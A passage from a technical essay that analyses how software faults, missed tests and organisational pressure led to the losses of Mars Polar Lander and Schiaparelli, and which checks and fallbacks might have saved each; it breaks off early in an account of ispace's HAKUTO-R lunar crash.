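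A negative altitude could do no damage yet, because the software tested altitude only in its next mode, terminal descent. It could not enter that mode until it had accepted the radar.

ESA's inquiry states that the check failed for more than 5 seconds. *ExoMars 2016 and 2020 Landers* (Montagna and Bolognino, 2018) gives the radar's rate as 20 readings a second, so the failure lasted for more than 100 readings, far too many for a transient. The check then timed out, and the software forced the radar into the navigation loop. It recorded the time-out at 14:46:46, 27 seconds after the radar came on. The inquiry does not account for the rest of those 27 seconds, during which the lander descended about two kilometres while its radar was working properly.

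The override existed because the lander could not land without its radar. Schiaparelli's designers had at least provided a fallback, which Mars Polar Lander's radar check lacked.

Their fallback makes sense if the radar is faulty, because a lander without radar will certainly crash, while one that uses a doubtful radar may not. Schiaparelli's radar was working, and the override was right to accept its readings, but it did not check or replace the attitude estimate. In the inquiry's words, the software "was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

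In FDIR terms, the software detected a fault and then skipped isolation. The designers had in effect done that step in advance by assuming that any disagreement would come from the radar. The recovery depended on that assumption, which the check could not test.

Schiaparelli had evidence on board that its attitude estimate was wrong. If the estimate, which was off by 165 degrees, had been correct, the radar would have been pointing at the sky, yet it was receiving steady echoes from the ground. The inquiry therefore called the estimated attitude clearly impossible and recommended that later landers check for such contradictions and for negative altitudes.

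Excluding the radar data would not have been enough to save Schiaparelli, because the software would have been left with an IMU-based altitude that was at least as wrong and no way to correct it. To land successfully, the software needed a new attitude estimate, and it had no procedure for making one at that stage. In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt Looking Forward to the ExoMars 2020* (2017), Martella, an engineer at Thales Alenia Space, treated this as a weakness of the whole approach and wrote of the "dramatic consequence" of any prolonged gyroscope saturation for a lander that merges its radar data with this kind of attitude estimate.

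### Eight seconds from the override to engine cutoff

After the override, the software entered terminal descent and began comparing the calculated altitude with the limit for releasing the back shell and parachute. Because that altitude was minus several kilometres, well below the limit, the lander released both within three seconds of the time-out. The thrusters started two seconds later.

The rule for stopping the thrusters depended on the lander's energy. For each kilogram, this is

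e = g h + v² / 2

where g is Martian gravity, h is the altitude and v is the vertical speed. The first term is the energy that the lander would still gain by falling to the ground, and the second is the energy of the motion that it already has. Together they give the energy with which each kilogram would hit the ground if the thrusters stopped at that moment, ignoring the air. This is a sensible quantity to limit, because the crushable structure underneath could absorb only so much.

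The inquiry does not give the threshold, but the planned landing indicates its size. Thales Alenia Space expected the lander to be moving at 4 to 7 kilometres per hour when its thrusters stopped at 2 metres, which gives an energy of 8 or 9 joules per kilogram. The next table compares this with the actual value when the thrusters stopped and with roughly what the software must have calculated. Its figures are estimates from the formula, assuming a speed of 80 metres per second, close to the descent speed under the parachute, and an attitude error of 165 degrees.

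| | Altitude | g h | v² / 2 | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned cutoff | 2 m | 7 J | 1 to 2 J | 8 to 9 J |
| Real situation | 3,700 m | 13,700 J | 3,200 J | 16,900 J |
| Software's estimate | −3,570 m | −13,200 J | 3,200 J | −10,000 J |

The lander's real energy was nearly 2,000 times too high for a cutoff. Its estimated energy was negative, which is impossible above the ground, and therefore below a threshold of 8 or 9. The speed term, which is always positive, was too small to cancel the altitude term of −13,200 joules. That would have required a descent at more than 160 metres per second, about twice the lander's real speed.

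The software's condition for stopping the thrusters was therefore met as soon as they started. They ran for three seconds only because the logic that controlled their pulses did not allow an earlier stop. ESA's inquiry notes that the thrusters seemed to work correctly while they ran.

The lander still had nearly all its fuel. It carried 46.2 kilograms of hydrazine, and Ball and colleagues report that engineers expected 20.9 kilograms to remain after a normal landing. The planned 30-second burn would therefore have used about 25.3 kilograms. At the same average rate, three seconds of thrust would have used about 2.5 kilograms.

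### The fall

Schiaparelli took 34 seconds to fall the last 3.7 kilometres. In a vacuum, a lander starting at 80 metres per second would have fallen that far in 28 seconds and hit the ground at about 184 metres per second. The thin Martian air slowed the fall noticeably, and the inquiry estimated the impact speed at about 150 metres per second. At that speed each kilogram carried about 11,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than a thousand times what the crushable structure would have had to absorb after the planned cutoff.

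Meanwhile, the software had started its surface programme. It switched on the lander's weather instruments in mid-air, and they sent back a single packet of data about their own condition. The orbiter relaying the signal lost it at 14:47:22, six seconds before impact and 43 seconds before Schiaparelli was due to land.

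## Why design reviews and tests missed both faults

Engineers had recorded Mars Polar Lander's false leg signals more than two years before the landing, but the people who wrote the touchdown software did not know about them. Schiaparelli's engineers did not expect the gyroscope to saturate, because their simulations left out the motion that caused it. They also never tested how the unit behaved when saturated.

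### A sentence missing from the software specification

Spacecraft engineers write requirements for the whole craft, then turn them into requirements for each part, including the software. For Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors, the system requirements came from a change summary dated 18 September 1996. Albee and colleagues found that the software specification included everything in that summary except the rule against using the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit later changed to 40 metres.

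The rule missing from the specification was also missing from the code and the tests. Testers check software against its specification, so nobody tested the rule, either on the touchdown code alone or on the whole system.

Even the original sentence gave no reason for the rule. It was meant to guard against failed sensors and transients, but it mentioned neither. Leveson (2004), in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, sees this as a common weakness. Standards and industry practice often forbid requirements that state what software must not do, so specifications tend to describe normal operation better than faults. She cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found in tests of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors came mostly from two causes, both of which contributed to Mars Polar Lander's touchdown fault: gaps between the written requirements and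 what the system needed, and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft.

### The leg tests and the code review

On 16 June 1997 engineers tested the unfolding of a landing leg and recorded a transient from its sensor, but nobody recognised its importance. On 30 June the software team held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, going through it together to look for mistakes. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. Albee and colleagues thought he would probably have known about the transients and could have told the programmers.

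They could only guess why the test result had not reached the software team by another route. The mechanical engineers may not have passed it on in time. A systems engineer who heard of it might have assumed, reasonably given the system requirements, that the 40-metre rule already dealt with the problem. The software team may never have told the mechanical engineers how the code used the sensors, in which case they would have had no reason to worry about a signal lasting a few hundredths of a second.

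Engineers had a better chance to catch the fault on 4 June 1998, when they unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown code running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. An error in the wiring drawing had led to the sensors being connected wrongly. After rewiring them, the technicians pushed on the footpads again and the signals came through, but they did not repeat the leg unfolding.

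Albee and colleagues wrote only that a rerun might have revealed the fault, and they seem right to be cautious. A transient signal at leg deployment would have set the stored variable to TRUE, but the software would not have commanded the engines to stop until it reached the 40-metre step. To reveal the fault, a rerun would have had to continue to that step, or someone would have had to be watching the variable.

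### The pattern that nobody tried

The engineers drew some confidence from their successful test with a sensor stuck at TRUE, but they never tested a signal that came and went.

There were few cases to try. Suppose a leg's sensor reads FALSE until the last three readings before 40 metres, and FALSE again immediately afterwards. Those three readings can form eight patterns. The table applies the published logic to all eight, and is not in the board's report.

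| Last three readings before 40 m | What the software does |
|---|---|
| FALSE, FALSE, FALSE | Waits for a real touchdown |
| One TRUE, in any position | Waits for a real touchdown |
| TRUE, FALSE, TRUE | Waits for a real touchdown |
| FALSE, TRUE, TRUE | Ignores this leg |
| TRUE, TRUE, TRUE | Ignores this leg |
| TRUE, TRUE, FALSE | Cuts the engines |

The first row is a normal descent, and the fifth is a stuck sensor. Only one of the eight patterns triggers the fault, but a tester who worked through all eight would have found it.

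Blackburn and colleagues later applied an automated version of this idea to the touchdown monitor, in *Mars Polar Lander Fault Identification Using Model-based Testing*. They modeled the software's requirements and used a set of tools, the Test Automation Framework, to generate tests from the model. These tests identified the fault. *Interface Driven Model Based Test Automation* (2002) describes how the framework turns a model into runnable tests. It maps test vectors, which are sets of inputs with their expected outputs, onto the real program's interfaces. From these it generates test drivers, small programs that run the tests on the finished software.

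The result is encouraging, but it is weakened by the fact that Blackburn and colleagues already knew the probable cause of the loss. A generated test also needs a correct expected output, which has to come from the requirements. The lander's software specification called for a landing signal after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor, but it did not say whether readings from before the 40-metre step counted. A model built from that specification could have treated the early engine cutoff as correct. However, writing the model would have forced someone to decide whether those readings counted, which might have been enough to expose the fault.

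### Fifty experts and a description of the code

The last review took place while the lander was flying to Mars. Its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost on 23 September 1999 because of a mix-up between English and metric units. JPL then assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for ways the lander might fail. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and works back through the events that could cause it.

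Their tree included a premature signal from a touchdown sensor. After Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to the team, the experts had no concerns. They issued their final report on 1 December, two days before the landing. Lockheed Martin's description evidently matched what the engineers had meant the code to do, and nobody checked it by feeding the code a brief false signal.

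Leveson points out that JPL's list of possible failures, drawn up after the loss, has only one entry for software in general, "Flight software fails to execute properly". She recommends naming specific dangers, such as software that shuts down the engines too early. That is good advice, but her criticism is weakened by the fact that the 1999 team had named almost exactly this danger and was still reassured.

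Someone accidentally pressed a button on the 2001 lander, which gave the software the brief signal that earlier tests had left out. Lockheed Martin's presentation on the problem is dated 28 January 2000, eight weeks after Mars Polar Lander's landing attempt.

### Schiaparelli's simulated parachute

ESA could not test a complete Mars landing on Earth, so it relied on a computer simulation to check that Schiaparelli could land. The simulator combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors, thrusters and navigation software. ESA's inquiry called this approach state of the art and noted that NASA worked the same way. It also warned that a mistake in any one model could ruin the result.

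The mistake was in the parachute model, which left out area oscillations, the rapid growing and shrinking of the canopy as it fills. The model also assumed the parachute would start to inflate in line with the lander's attitude at the moment of firing, which NASA's experience contradicted. The inquiry concluded that area oscillations alone could explain the violent rotation.

NASA already knew about this behaviour from wind tunnels and its own missions. A conference paper of March 2013, three years before Schiaparelli's launch, described the parachute models NASA had used for its Curiosity rover. The unsteady forces grow quickly above Mach 1.4 and become severe at about Mach 2. Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the range its engineers had predicted. After the crash, NASA and JPL ran the deployment through their own model, and a significant number of runs exceeded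 the gyroscope's limit.

In at least one of ESA's simulations, Schiaparelli rotated at more than 150 degrees per second, close to the gyroscope's limit of about 187.5. Nobody followed this up by simulating the same case under less favourable conditions, such as a larger angle between the lander and its parachute line. The engineers did not worry about saturation because they expected the real rates to stay below the limit.

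### What more runs could not reveal

ESA used the simulator for Monte Carlo analysis. This means running a simulation many times with randomly chosen values for uncertain inputs, such as the wind, and counting how often something goes wrong. If k runs out of N exceed a limit, the estimated chance of exceeding it is p = k / N, with a typical random error of

√(p (1 − p) / N)

Quadrupling the number of runs halves this error. However, the formula only measures how close the estimate is to the answer the model would give after infinitely many runs. If the model leaves out a force, that answer is wrong, and extra runs won't correct it.

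To illustrate how large the difference can be with invented numbers, suppose a model without area oscillations gives peak rotation rates on a bell curve, with an average of 60 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 25. Including the oscillations would add 100 degrees per second to every peak.

| | Average peak rate | Chance of exceeding 150°/s | Chance of exceeding 187.5°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
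| Without oscillations | 60°/s | about 1 in 6,300 | about 1 in 6 million |
| With oscillations | 160°/s | about 66% | about 14% |

Ten thousand runs of the first model would typically produce one or two cases above 150 and none above 187.5. An engineer might reasonably dismiss those cases as rare extremes. A hundred million runs would give a more precise estimate of the chance of saturation, but it would still be about 1 in 6 million.

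The inquiry recommended adding worst-case analysis, in which engineers set the most important inputs to unfavourable values. Worst-case analysis alone has the same weakness if the model leaves out the important force. The inquiry therefore also suggested a much cruder parachute model for the next lander: an oscillating force that changes in strength and direction. Engineers can use this model without knowing how a canopy behaves at twice the speed of sound. They make the force strong enough to cover what they don't know and test whether the navigation software still works.

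### A sensor that nobody tested above its limit

A more realistic parachute model alone might not have exposed the problem, because the simulations also needed the IMU's real persistence time to reproduce the crash. The prime contractor, not the IMU's supplier, had written the mathematical model of the IMU for the simulations. If that model used the expected persistence time of 15 milliseconds, as seems likely, a simulated saturation would have caused only a small attitude error, and the simulated lander would probably have landed safely.

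The prime contractor did not clearly specify the persistence time to the supplier, and the engineers who accepted the finished unit neither measured nor recorded it. ESA's inquiry found that nobody tested how the IMU behaved when saturated after delivery.

The avionics test bench, a laboratory set-up for running the flight software with realistic electronics, could not stimulate the IMU and pass its readings through the navigation software. Its engineering model of the IMU was used only to check electrical connections and the signs of the signals. The bench also used simplified parachute dynamics so that the calculations could keep up with real time. These limits probably also explain why testing missed the sign error in the software's handling of saturation, which had no effect unless the gyroscope saturated.

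Europe had lost a rocket after a similar gap in testing 20 years earlier. The first Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded in June 1996 after software in its inertial reference system, which supplied guidance and attitude data, failed on a value too large for it to store. Leveson reports that engineers had tested with simulated output from this system instead of the system itself. The Ariane investigators concluded that including almost the entire system in the tests would have been technically feasible and could have revealed the fault.

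### Budgets and schedules

Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blames inadequate testing as well as missing code for the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by a team that NASA appointed, gives early engine shutdown as the probable direct cause and inadequate software design and system testing as the underlying one. It attributes weaknesses in testing and analysis partly to a shortage of money.

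JPL ran Mars Polar Lander and Mars Climate Orbiter as a single project, Mars '98, which cost about $190 million in 1999 dollars. Mars Pathfinder had cost about $200 million for one lander and a small rover, and Mars '98 carried about three times as much science. The team judged the project underfunded by at least 30 per cent, a shortfall of at least $57 million if the percentage refers to what the project received, or $81 million if it refers to what the project needed.

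The launch date, rocket and scientific payload were largely fixed, so the pressure to limit costs reduced safety margins instead. JPL managers believed that NASA headquarters would not allow any cost increase, while headquarters took JPL's positive reports as agreement that the budget was workable.

Albee and colleagues report that JPL's project team had only about 10 technical and management staff and relied heavily on Lockheed Martin, where much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person. If that person missed a code review, there could easily be nobody in the room who knew how a sensor behaved.

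Schiaparelli's project was also short of money throughout. ESA's inquiry says this led the team to switch, partway through development, from redundant avionics to a single-string design, in which critical units have no backup. The team was also under pressure to meet the 2016 launch window, because opportunities to fly to Mars come only every 26 months. According to the inquiry, the combination "opened the door for undue shortcuts in FDIR implementation".

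The missing backups probably made little difference. A second IMU of the same type would have experienced the same rotation and reached the same limit. Ariane 5 had a backup inertial system, but the main and backup computers both shut down when they met the same unexpected value. The financial pressure more likely mattered because it took time and attention away from fault analysis.

### Whether the root cause was organisational

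The case for an organisational cause rests partly on the number of other problems investigators found. Albee and colleagues were able to rate the quality of pre-launch checks for 44 functions. By a count of their table, they judged the checks inadequate for 14, including touchdown sensing. A project would normally expect to launch with no inadequately checked functions.

One oversight can't easily explain all the missed errors, because there were two more in the software that was supposed to switch Mars Polar Lander to a backup radio receiver if it received nothing from Earth. After landing, the software would not start its countdown to the switch until it had received a command, so it could not respond if the receiver had failed during the descent. The tests missed this because testers sent the simulated lander a command after each successful touchdown, before simulating the receiver failure.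 The second error set the countdown to 24 hours and restarted it every time the lander woke up, so it could never finish, because the lander would never stay awake that long.

Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents, including Mars Polar Lander and Ariane 5. She found that overconfidence in software was behind most of the other problems, and that in every case one engineering group lacked information that another had. Her account fits the June 1997 leg test well. But she studied only accidents, so her paper cannot show how often successful projects have the same weaknesses.

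NASA's independent team compared three successful missions with three failures. Experienced managers ran the successful Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder missions, while less experienced managers ran the three that failed. Deep Space 1, a test of new spacecraft technology, also had an inexperienced manager and thin margins, but it succeeded with help from senior staff and a launch delay of several months. A Mars mission delayed that long would have had to wait for the next launch window. The comparison supports the organisational explanation, but it covers only six missions, and the team already knew how each had ended.

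Leveson warns against blaming an accident on poor testing, since it is always easy afterwards to think of a test that would have found the fault. The same caution applies to blaming budgets and long hours. More money would not necessarily have paid for the right work. For example, ESA cancelled a high-altitude drop test of Schiaparelli's parachute, but the test would have taken place below the speed of sound, and the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the problem at Mach 2.

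The missing line of code explains Mars Polar Lander's probable crash better than the budget does, because adding the line would certainly have prevented this particular shutdown, while another $60 million might not have. Organisational causes such as the budget better explain why nobody noticed the omission and why the Phoenix team later found more than a dozen further problems in the same basic design. Technical and organisational causes are harder to separate for Schiaparelli, because checking a sensor's specification against the real unit is both a technical test and a management responsibility. According to ESA's inquiry, the other root causes "would probably never have been identified" if the saturation flag had been as brief as the engineers believed.

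## Which checks would have saved each lander

Better tests might have exposed both faults before launch. Checks in the flight software could also have caught them during the descent, and several would have worked even if nobody had known about the leg transients or the IMU's long persistence time. But a check that rejects a value saves a lander only if the software can then do something safe. For Mars Polar Lander, "saved" means only saved from an early engine shutdown, because another fault may have destroyed it first.

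### A normal reading at an impossible moment

The simplest plausibility check is a range check, which rejects any value outside fixed limits. It would not have helped Mars Polar Lander, because a leg sensor can report only TRUE or FALSE, and the software has to accept TRUE at some point to stop the engines. The software can rule out a touchdown signal only by comparing it with other data, such as an altitude of 1,500 metres or engines that have not started.

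The radar could not supply an altitude when the legs unfolded, because the lander was due to switch it on 1.5 seconds later. But the software could have discarded every touchdown signal until it commanded the engines to start, since no landing was possible before then. This would have removed the false signal long before it could do harm.

A check at 40 metres could have used altitude and speed together. The lander was due to pass that height at 13 metres per second. Even with its engines off, the time it needed to reach the ground follows from

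13t + 3.7t² / 2 = 40, which gives t ≈ 2.3 seconds

For the stored touchdown signal to be real, the lander would have had to reach the ground within a hundredth of a second, travelling at about 4,000 metres per second. After two seconds it would still have been at least 14 metres up, so the software could have ignored all touchdown signals until then without rejecting a real landing. It would also have had to clear the stored TRUE, which would otherwise have cut the engines as soon as the two seconds were up.

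### Four ways to prevent the early shutdown

The table compares four simpler fixes, with two versions of the last. The times and probabilities are calculations that the review board did not publish.

| Fix | Would it have prevented the early shutdown? | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the stored state | Yes | One line of code, no delay |
| Ignore the legs above 40 m | Yes | At most 20 ms to test the sensors at 40 m |
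| Test the stored state in the health check | Yes | About a 1 in 8 chance of having no cutoff signal |
| Require four TRUE readings in a row | Probably | Up to 40 of the 50 ms allowed for the cutoff |
| Require five TRUE readings in a row | Almost certainly | Up to all 50 ms |

The 2001 team chose the reset as its fix. Their version clears IndicatorState on every pass, but clearing it once at 40 metres would have worked equally well. Below that height, the engines stop on the same pass that sets the variable for a trusted leg, so no old value remains to cause a false shutdown on a later pass.

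The system requirements had asked the software to ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres. The health check would still have needed two readings from each leg before the software could trust its sensor. Those take at most 20 milliseconds, during which the lander descends about 26 centimetres. Leveson argues that running software before it is needed raises risk significantly, even when the reason seems good, as it did here. The reason was to keep the processor's workload nearly constant, and the software could have done that by reading the sensors early and discarding the readings.

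Neither fix protects against a long false signal in the last 40 metres. Albee and colleagues found that the sensor circuit had no electrical filtering, and they thought a very fast transient might reach the software. But the two-reading rule already rejects anything shorter than 10 milliseconds, and the longer transients came from the legs unfolding about a minute earlier, so the remaining risk was probably small.

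Leveson recommends reasonableness checks on a program's internal states as well as its inputs, but the health check at 40 metres tested only the inputs. The most natural repair seems to be to test the stored state too, marking a leg as failed whenever IndicatorState was already TRUE. This would have kept the engines running, but the software would then have ignored a sensor that was working again.

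In tests on the 2001 lander, a leg had an average 50 per cent chance of a false touchdown. If each leg of Mars Polar Lander had the same chance independently, all three would have given false touchdowns in one descent out of eight (0.5³). The lander would then have reached the ground with no trusted sensor to stop its engines, and it might have tipped over. In another three descents out of eight, at least one sensor would still have been trusted, but a leg with a distrusted sensor would have touched first. The engines would have kept running until a leg with a trusted sensor touched the ground. At the planned 2.4 metres per second, a lander sinks 12 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so on uneven ground that contact could easily have come too late.

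This is still much better than a crash in nearly nine descents out of ten. But resetting the variable avoids the problem entirely, because the software discards its old conclusion and can still use the sensor.

### How many readings to wait for

Requiring more readings in a row is a common defence against transients, and it needs no knowledge of when they occur. With readings every 10 milliseconds and a rule of n readings, a false signal lasting d milliseconds has no chance of passing if d is below 10(n − 1), and it always passes from 10n upwards. In between,

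chance of passing = (d − 10(n − 1)) / 10

Detecting a real touchdown also requires n readings, which takes between 10(n − 1) and 10n milliseconds. The table applies this to the longest mean duration in the leg tests (33 milliseconds) and to one of the longer transients from the 2001 lander (25 milliseconds).

| Readings in a row | A 25 ms transient passes | A 33 ms transient passes | Time to detect a real touchdown | Least time left from 50 ms |
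|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always | always | 10–20 ms | 30 ms |
| 3 | 50% | always | 20–30 ms | 20 ms |
| 4 | never | 30% | 30–40 ms | 10 ms |
| 5 | never | never | 40–50 ms | none |

Requiring four readings would have rejected all six transients from the 2001 lander, the longest of which lasted 26.5 milliseconds. It would still have let through some transients longer than 30 milliseconds, and it could have left only 10 milliseconds to close the engine valves. Requiring five readings would have rejected all transients up to 40 milliseconds, but it could have used up the whole time limit before the software sent the command to close the valves.

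Reading the sensors more often would have helped only a little. Any rule based on duration alone has to wait longer than 33 milliseconds to reject a signal of that length, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds before the deadline for everything else. Timing distinguishes false signals from a real touchdown far better, since the transients came about a minute before any possible landing.

### Checks on Schiaparelli's estimates

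Schiaparelli's software compared its radar with its IMU, but ESA's inquiry found that the software's checks assumed the attitude estimate was perfect. The inquiry's Recommendation 05 lists five checks for later landers. The table adds a sixth, based on the radar echoes, which the inquiry discusses elsewhere, and gives the time from each check firing to the parachute's release at 14:46:49.

| Check | When it would have fired | Time left | What it would have shown |
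|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Within seconds of the parachute opening | Over a minute | Attitude wrong |
| Vertical acceleration | 14:46:46, or soon after the parachute opened if already running | 3 s, or over a minute | IMU-based estimate wrong |
| Altitude sign | Probably by 14:46:19 | About 30 s | Altitude wrong, cause unknown |
| Radar echoes | Soon after 14:46:19 | Nearly 30 s | Attitude wrong |
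| Pre-flight timeline | Probably by 14:46:19 | About 30 s | Altitude wrong, cause unknown |
| Sudden altitude change | Probably 14:46:46 | 3 s | Altitude wrong, cause unknown |

The inquiry does not specify how the attitude check should work, but the obvious version would reject any estimate that the lander is upside down while it hangs from an open parachute. It would need to wait a few seconds for the swinging to die down. Schiaparelli's estimate was about 165 degrees wrong and stayed that way, so the check would have caught the error well before the heat shield dropped.

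The saturation flag could have provided an even earlier warning. The software could have timed how long the flag stayed set and calculated the largest possible resulting error. At 187.5 degrees per second, the attitude estimate turns by about 19 degrees in a tenth of a second, which is already far too much to ignore. In Recommendation 12, the inquiry suggests that the next lander might ignore its IMU while the parachute opens.

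If Schiaparelli's software had held its last attitude for that second instead of integrating a constant turn rate, the attitude error would probably have been no more than about 24 degrees, the estimated width of a full swing. An error of that size would have made the altitude calculated from the radar's 4,764-metre slant range at 14:46:38 about 9 per cent too low. This is a serious error, but the calculated altitude would have stayed positive.

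The vertical acceleration check tests whether the lander appears to be accelerating towards the ground faster than gravity allows, which is impossible under a parachute or with its engines firing downwards. On Mars the limit is 3.7 metres per second squared. With the attitude estimate 165 degrees off, the software would have calculated about 7.3. The calculation doesn't use the radar, so the check would have pointed to the IMU side as the source of the error. The inquiry recommends the check for terminal descent and landing, which would have left three seconds to react, but running it from parachute opening would have given the lander more than a minute.

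Radar echoes give equally direct evidence about the attitude. Schiaparelli's outer beams pointed 20 degrees away from its axis, so if the estimated tilt of 165 degrees had been right, all four beams would have pointed at the sky. A single echo would not have disproved the estimate, because it might have come from the falling heat shield. But steady echoes in all four beams, with ranges that shrank as the lander descended, could only have come from the ground, even if the ranges themselves were inaccurate.

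A pre-flight timeline gives the altitude that engineers expect at each moment. Schiaparelli was due to land at 14:48:05 after a burn of about 30 seconds, which puts the planned release of its parachute at roughly 14:47:33. Schiaparelli released it about 44 seconds early. Checking the timeline could have kept the parachute attached while the software looked for the fault. A timeline is not accurate enough to land a craft by itself, because at 70 metres per second a ten-second error puts the expected altitude off by 700 metres.

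The check for sudden changes is less useful than the inquiry's example suggests. In that example, the altitude drops from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second, but Schiaparelli's estimate may never have made that jump. The rough calculation that gives 7.3 metres per second squared also indicates that the IMU-based altitude had sunk below zero gradually, which would not trigger the check. The estimate probably jumped when the software accepted the radar and replaced one wrong altitude with another that differed by several kilometres, three seconds before the lander lost its parachute.

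A wrong value can also change in a believable way. Grover, Cichy and Desai's *Overview of the Phoenix Entry, Descent and Landing System Architecture* describes a check on altitude changes that failed in simulation. Engineers on NASA's Phoenix lander knew that its radar might lock on to the discarded heat shield, so they added a rule that an increasing altitude meant the radar was tracking the heat shield as it fell away. In December 2006 a detailed simulation showed that the radar could instead return an altitude that was 5 kilometres too low but decreasing, as the true altitude would be, so the wrong reading passed the check. The engineers delayed switching on the radar by 40 seconds, and when that did not fully remove the danger, they changed the radar's software three months before launch.

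### Why a sign check would not have been enough

A negative altitude is an obvious error, and a one-line check would probably have caught it on Schiaparelli about 30 seconds before the parachute release. Engineers could have written the check without foreseeing that a gyroscope would saturate. But it would only have shown that the altitude was wrong, and the lander would still have needed a correct one.

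Suppose the software had rejected every negative altitude and done nothing else. It would never have met the condition for releasing the parachute, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 70 metres per second, its planned speed at release. The energy would have been

70² / 2 = 2,450 joules per kilogram

That is less than a quarter of the energy of the real crash. But it is nearly 300 times the 8 or 9 joules per kilogram expected at the planned engine cutoff, so the lander would still have been wrecked.

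Replacing negative altitudes with zero, a common programming shortcut, would not have helped. Zero is also below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander would have released it just as early. The software also could not have gone back to its last good altitude, because the attitude error had been corrupting the estimate for almost a minute before the radar came on.

### Landing without a trusted attitude

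Schiaparelli did have a good substitute for the missing altitude. It was hanging from a parachute, its swings had died down to less than 3 degrees, and its radar was working. For a central beam 3 degrees from the vertical, the slant-range formula gives

h = r cos(3°) ≈ 0.9986r

The slant range therefore equals the altitude to within about 0.1 per cent, a difference of less than 7 metres at 4,764 metres and less than 1.5 metres at 1,000 metres. Even a tilt of 5 degrees makes an error of only 0.4 per cent. A fallback could have ignored the attitude estimate, used the central beam's reading as the altitude and released the parachute at about the right height.

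This does not solve the powered part of the descent. After the parachute is released, nothing holds the lander upright, and the software needs a correct attitude estimate to aim the thrust. An estimate that is 165 degrees wrong would make it steer the wrong way.

The software could have reset its attitude while the lander was still on the parachute, by assuming that it was hanging straight down. The gyroscopes were working normally again and could have tracked later movements from there. A leftover error of 3 degrees is small but not harmless. To cancel gravity and remove 70 metres per second in 30 seconds, the thrusters have to supply about 6 metres per second squared on average. If they point 3 degrees off for the whole burn, they add a sideways speed of

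6 × sin(3°) × 30 ≈ 9 metres per second

The radar could have corrected most of this, because it also measured speed along the lander's own axes. The software could then have cancelled a sideways drift without knowing which way was north.

ESA's inquiry suggests using the radar to find the tilt as well. At 1,000 metres above flat ground, each of the three outer beams measures 1,064 metres if the lander is upright. If the lander tilts 5 degrees so that one of these beams points further from the vertical, that beam measures about 1,103 metres and the other two about 1,052. The software can calculate the tilt from this difference of roughly 50 metres. However, ground sloping at 5 degrees would produce the same pattern as a 5-degree tilt.

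The inquiry believed that, with the equipment on board, a landing "could potentially have been achieved" even after the software had mishandled the saturation. BBC News left out "potentially" when it reported this view. A landing seems plausible, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The lander would have needed a new set of control modes as well as the checks, and the published inquiry contains no simulation of such a landing. Schiaparelli's thrusters also ran for only three seconds, so the flight never showed that even the normal powered descent worked.

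In Recommendation 06, the inquiry called for two things Schiaparelli lacked: navigation that keeps working whatever motion the parachute causes, and software modes for landing in degraded conditions using the radar or additional sensors. The inquiry held that such modes can be useful even on a lander without backup equipment, since Schiaparelli already carried partly overlapping sources of information.

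### Detecting the fault, finding it and having a fallback

The two landers lacked different parts of FDIR.

Mars Polar Lander's software had no test that could recognise the stored touchdown signal as false. One line of code would have been enough to fix this. The faulty input would have been easy to find, because the error was in a single variable for each affected leg. The lander also had a fallback, since its engines were running and it only had to continue its descent until a leg really touched the ground.

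Schiaparelli's software detected the disagreement more than eight seconds before it released the parachute. But it could not tell which input was faulty, and its only fallback, forcing the radar into the navigation loop, was meant for a radar fault. Another check that only detected a wrong altitude would have added little. The echo check would have identified the attitude estimate as the problem, but the software would still have needed a way to replace that estimate in order to land.

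In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, NASA software specialist Prokop (2024) reviewed 55 serious software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In about 85 per cent, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, which is some evidence that detection is a widespread problem. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, can detect a stopped computer fairly easily. Neither Mars lander's computer stopped responding, so a watchdog would not have raised an alarm.

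Prokop judged that additional code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents, including the loss of Mars Polar Lander, but noted that this was a judgement in hindsight. The same caution applies to every check proposed after an accident. For example, requiring four readings instead of two makes sense only to someone who already knows how long the transients last. Clearing an old variable or rejecting a negative altitude takes much less foresight, so it is more believable that a careful engineer would have done it in advance.

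Engineers also cannot check everything. Leveson points out that spacecraft computers have limited memory and processing power, and that tight timing can rule out extensive checks, so a project has to work out which variables most need protection. For Schiaparelli, altitude and attitude would have been near the top of the list, because a wrong value could release the parachute and stop the thrusters.

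Fallbacks take more work than checks, since engineers have to design and test another way of flying the craft. They can also introduce faults of their own. Leveson cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

Prokop recommends backups that are simpler than the main software and different from it, especially in their requirements and tests. Using the slant range as the altitude fits this advice because it needs only one radar beam and no attitude estimate. The powered descent in the last half-minute would have been much harder to simplify, and most of the work of saving Schiaparelli would have gone into it.

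## Later landers, and a check that rejected a true altitude

An extra check can also cause a crash when the sensors are working. HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a Moon lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 26 April 2023 after its software rejected a correct altitude reading as a sensor fault.

### Over the crater rim

The lander measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder and also estimated it with an inertial measurement unit (IMU). SpaceNews reports that the two values matched until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, on its way to a landing site inside. There the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount.

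The reading was right, but the software compared the rangefinder with its own estimate and rejected any reading that was too far off:

accept the reading only if |measured altitude − estimated altitude| ≤ limit

The table follows ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), which does not give the limit or the time of the rim crossing.

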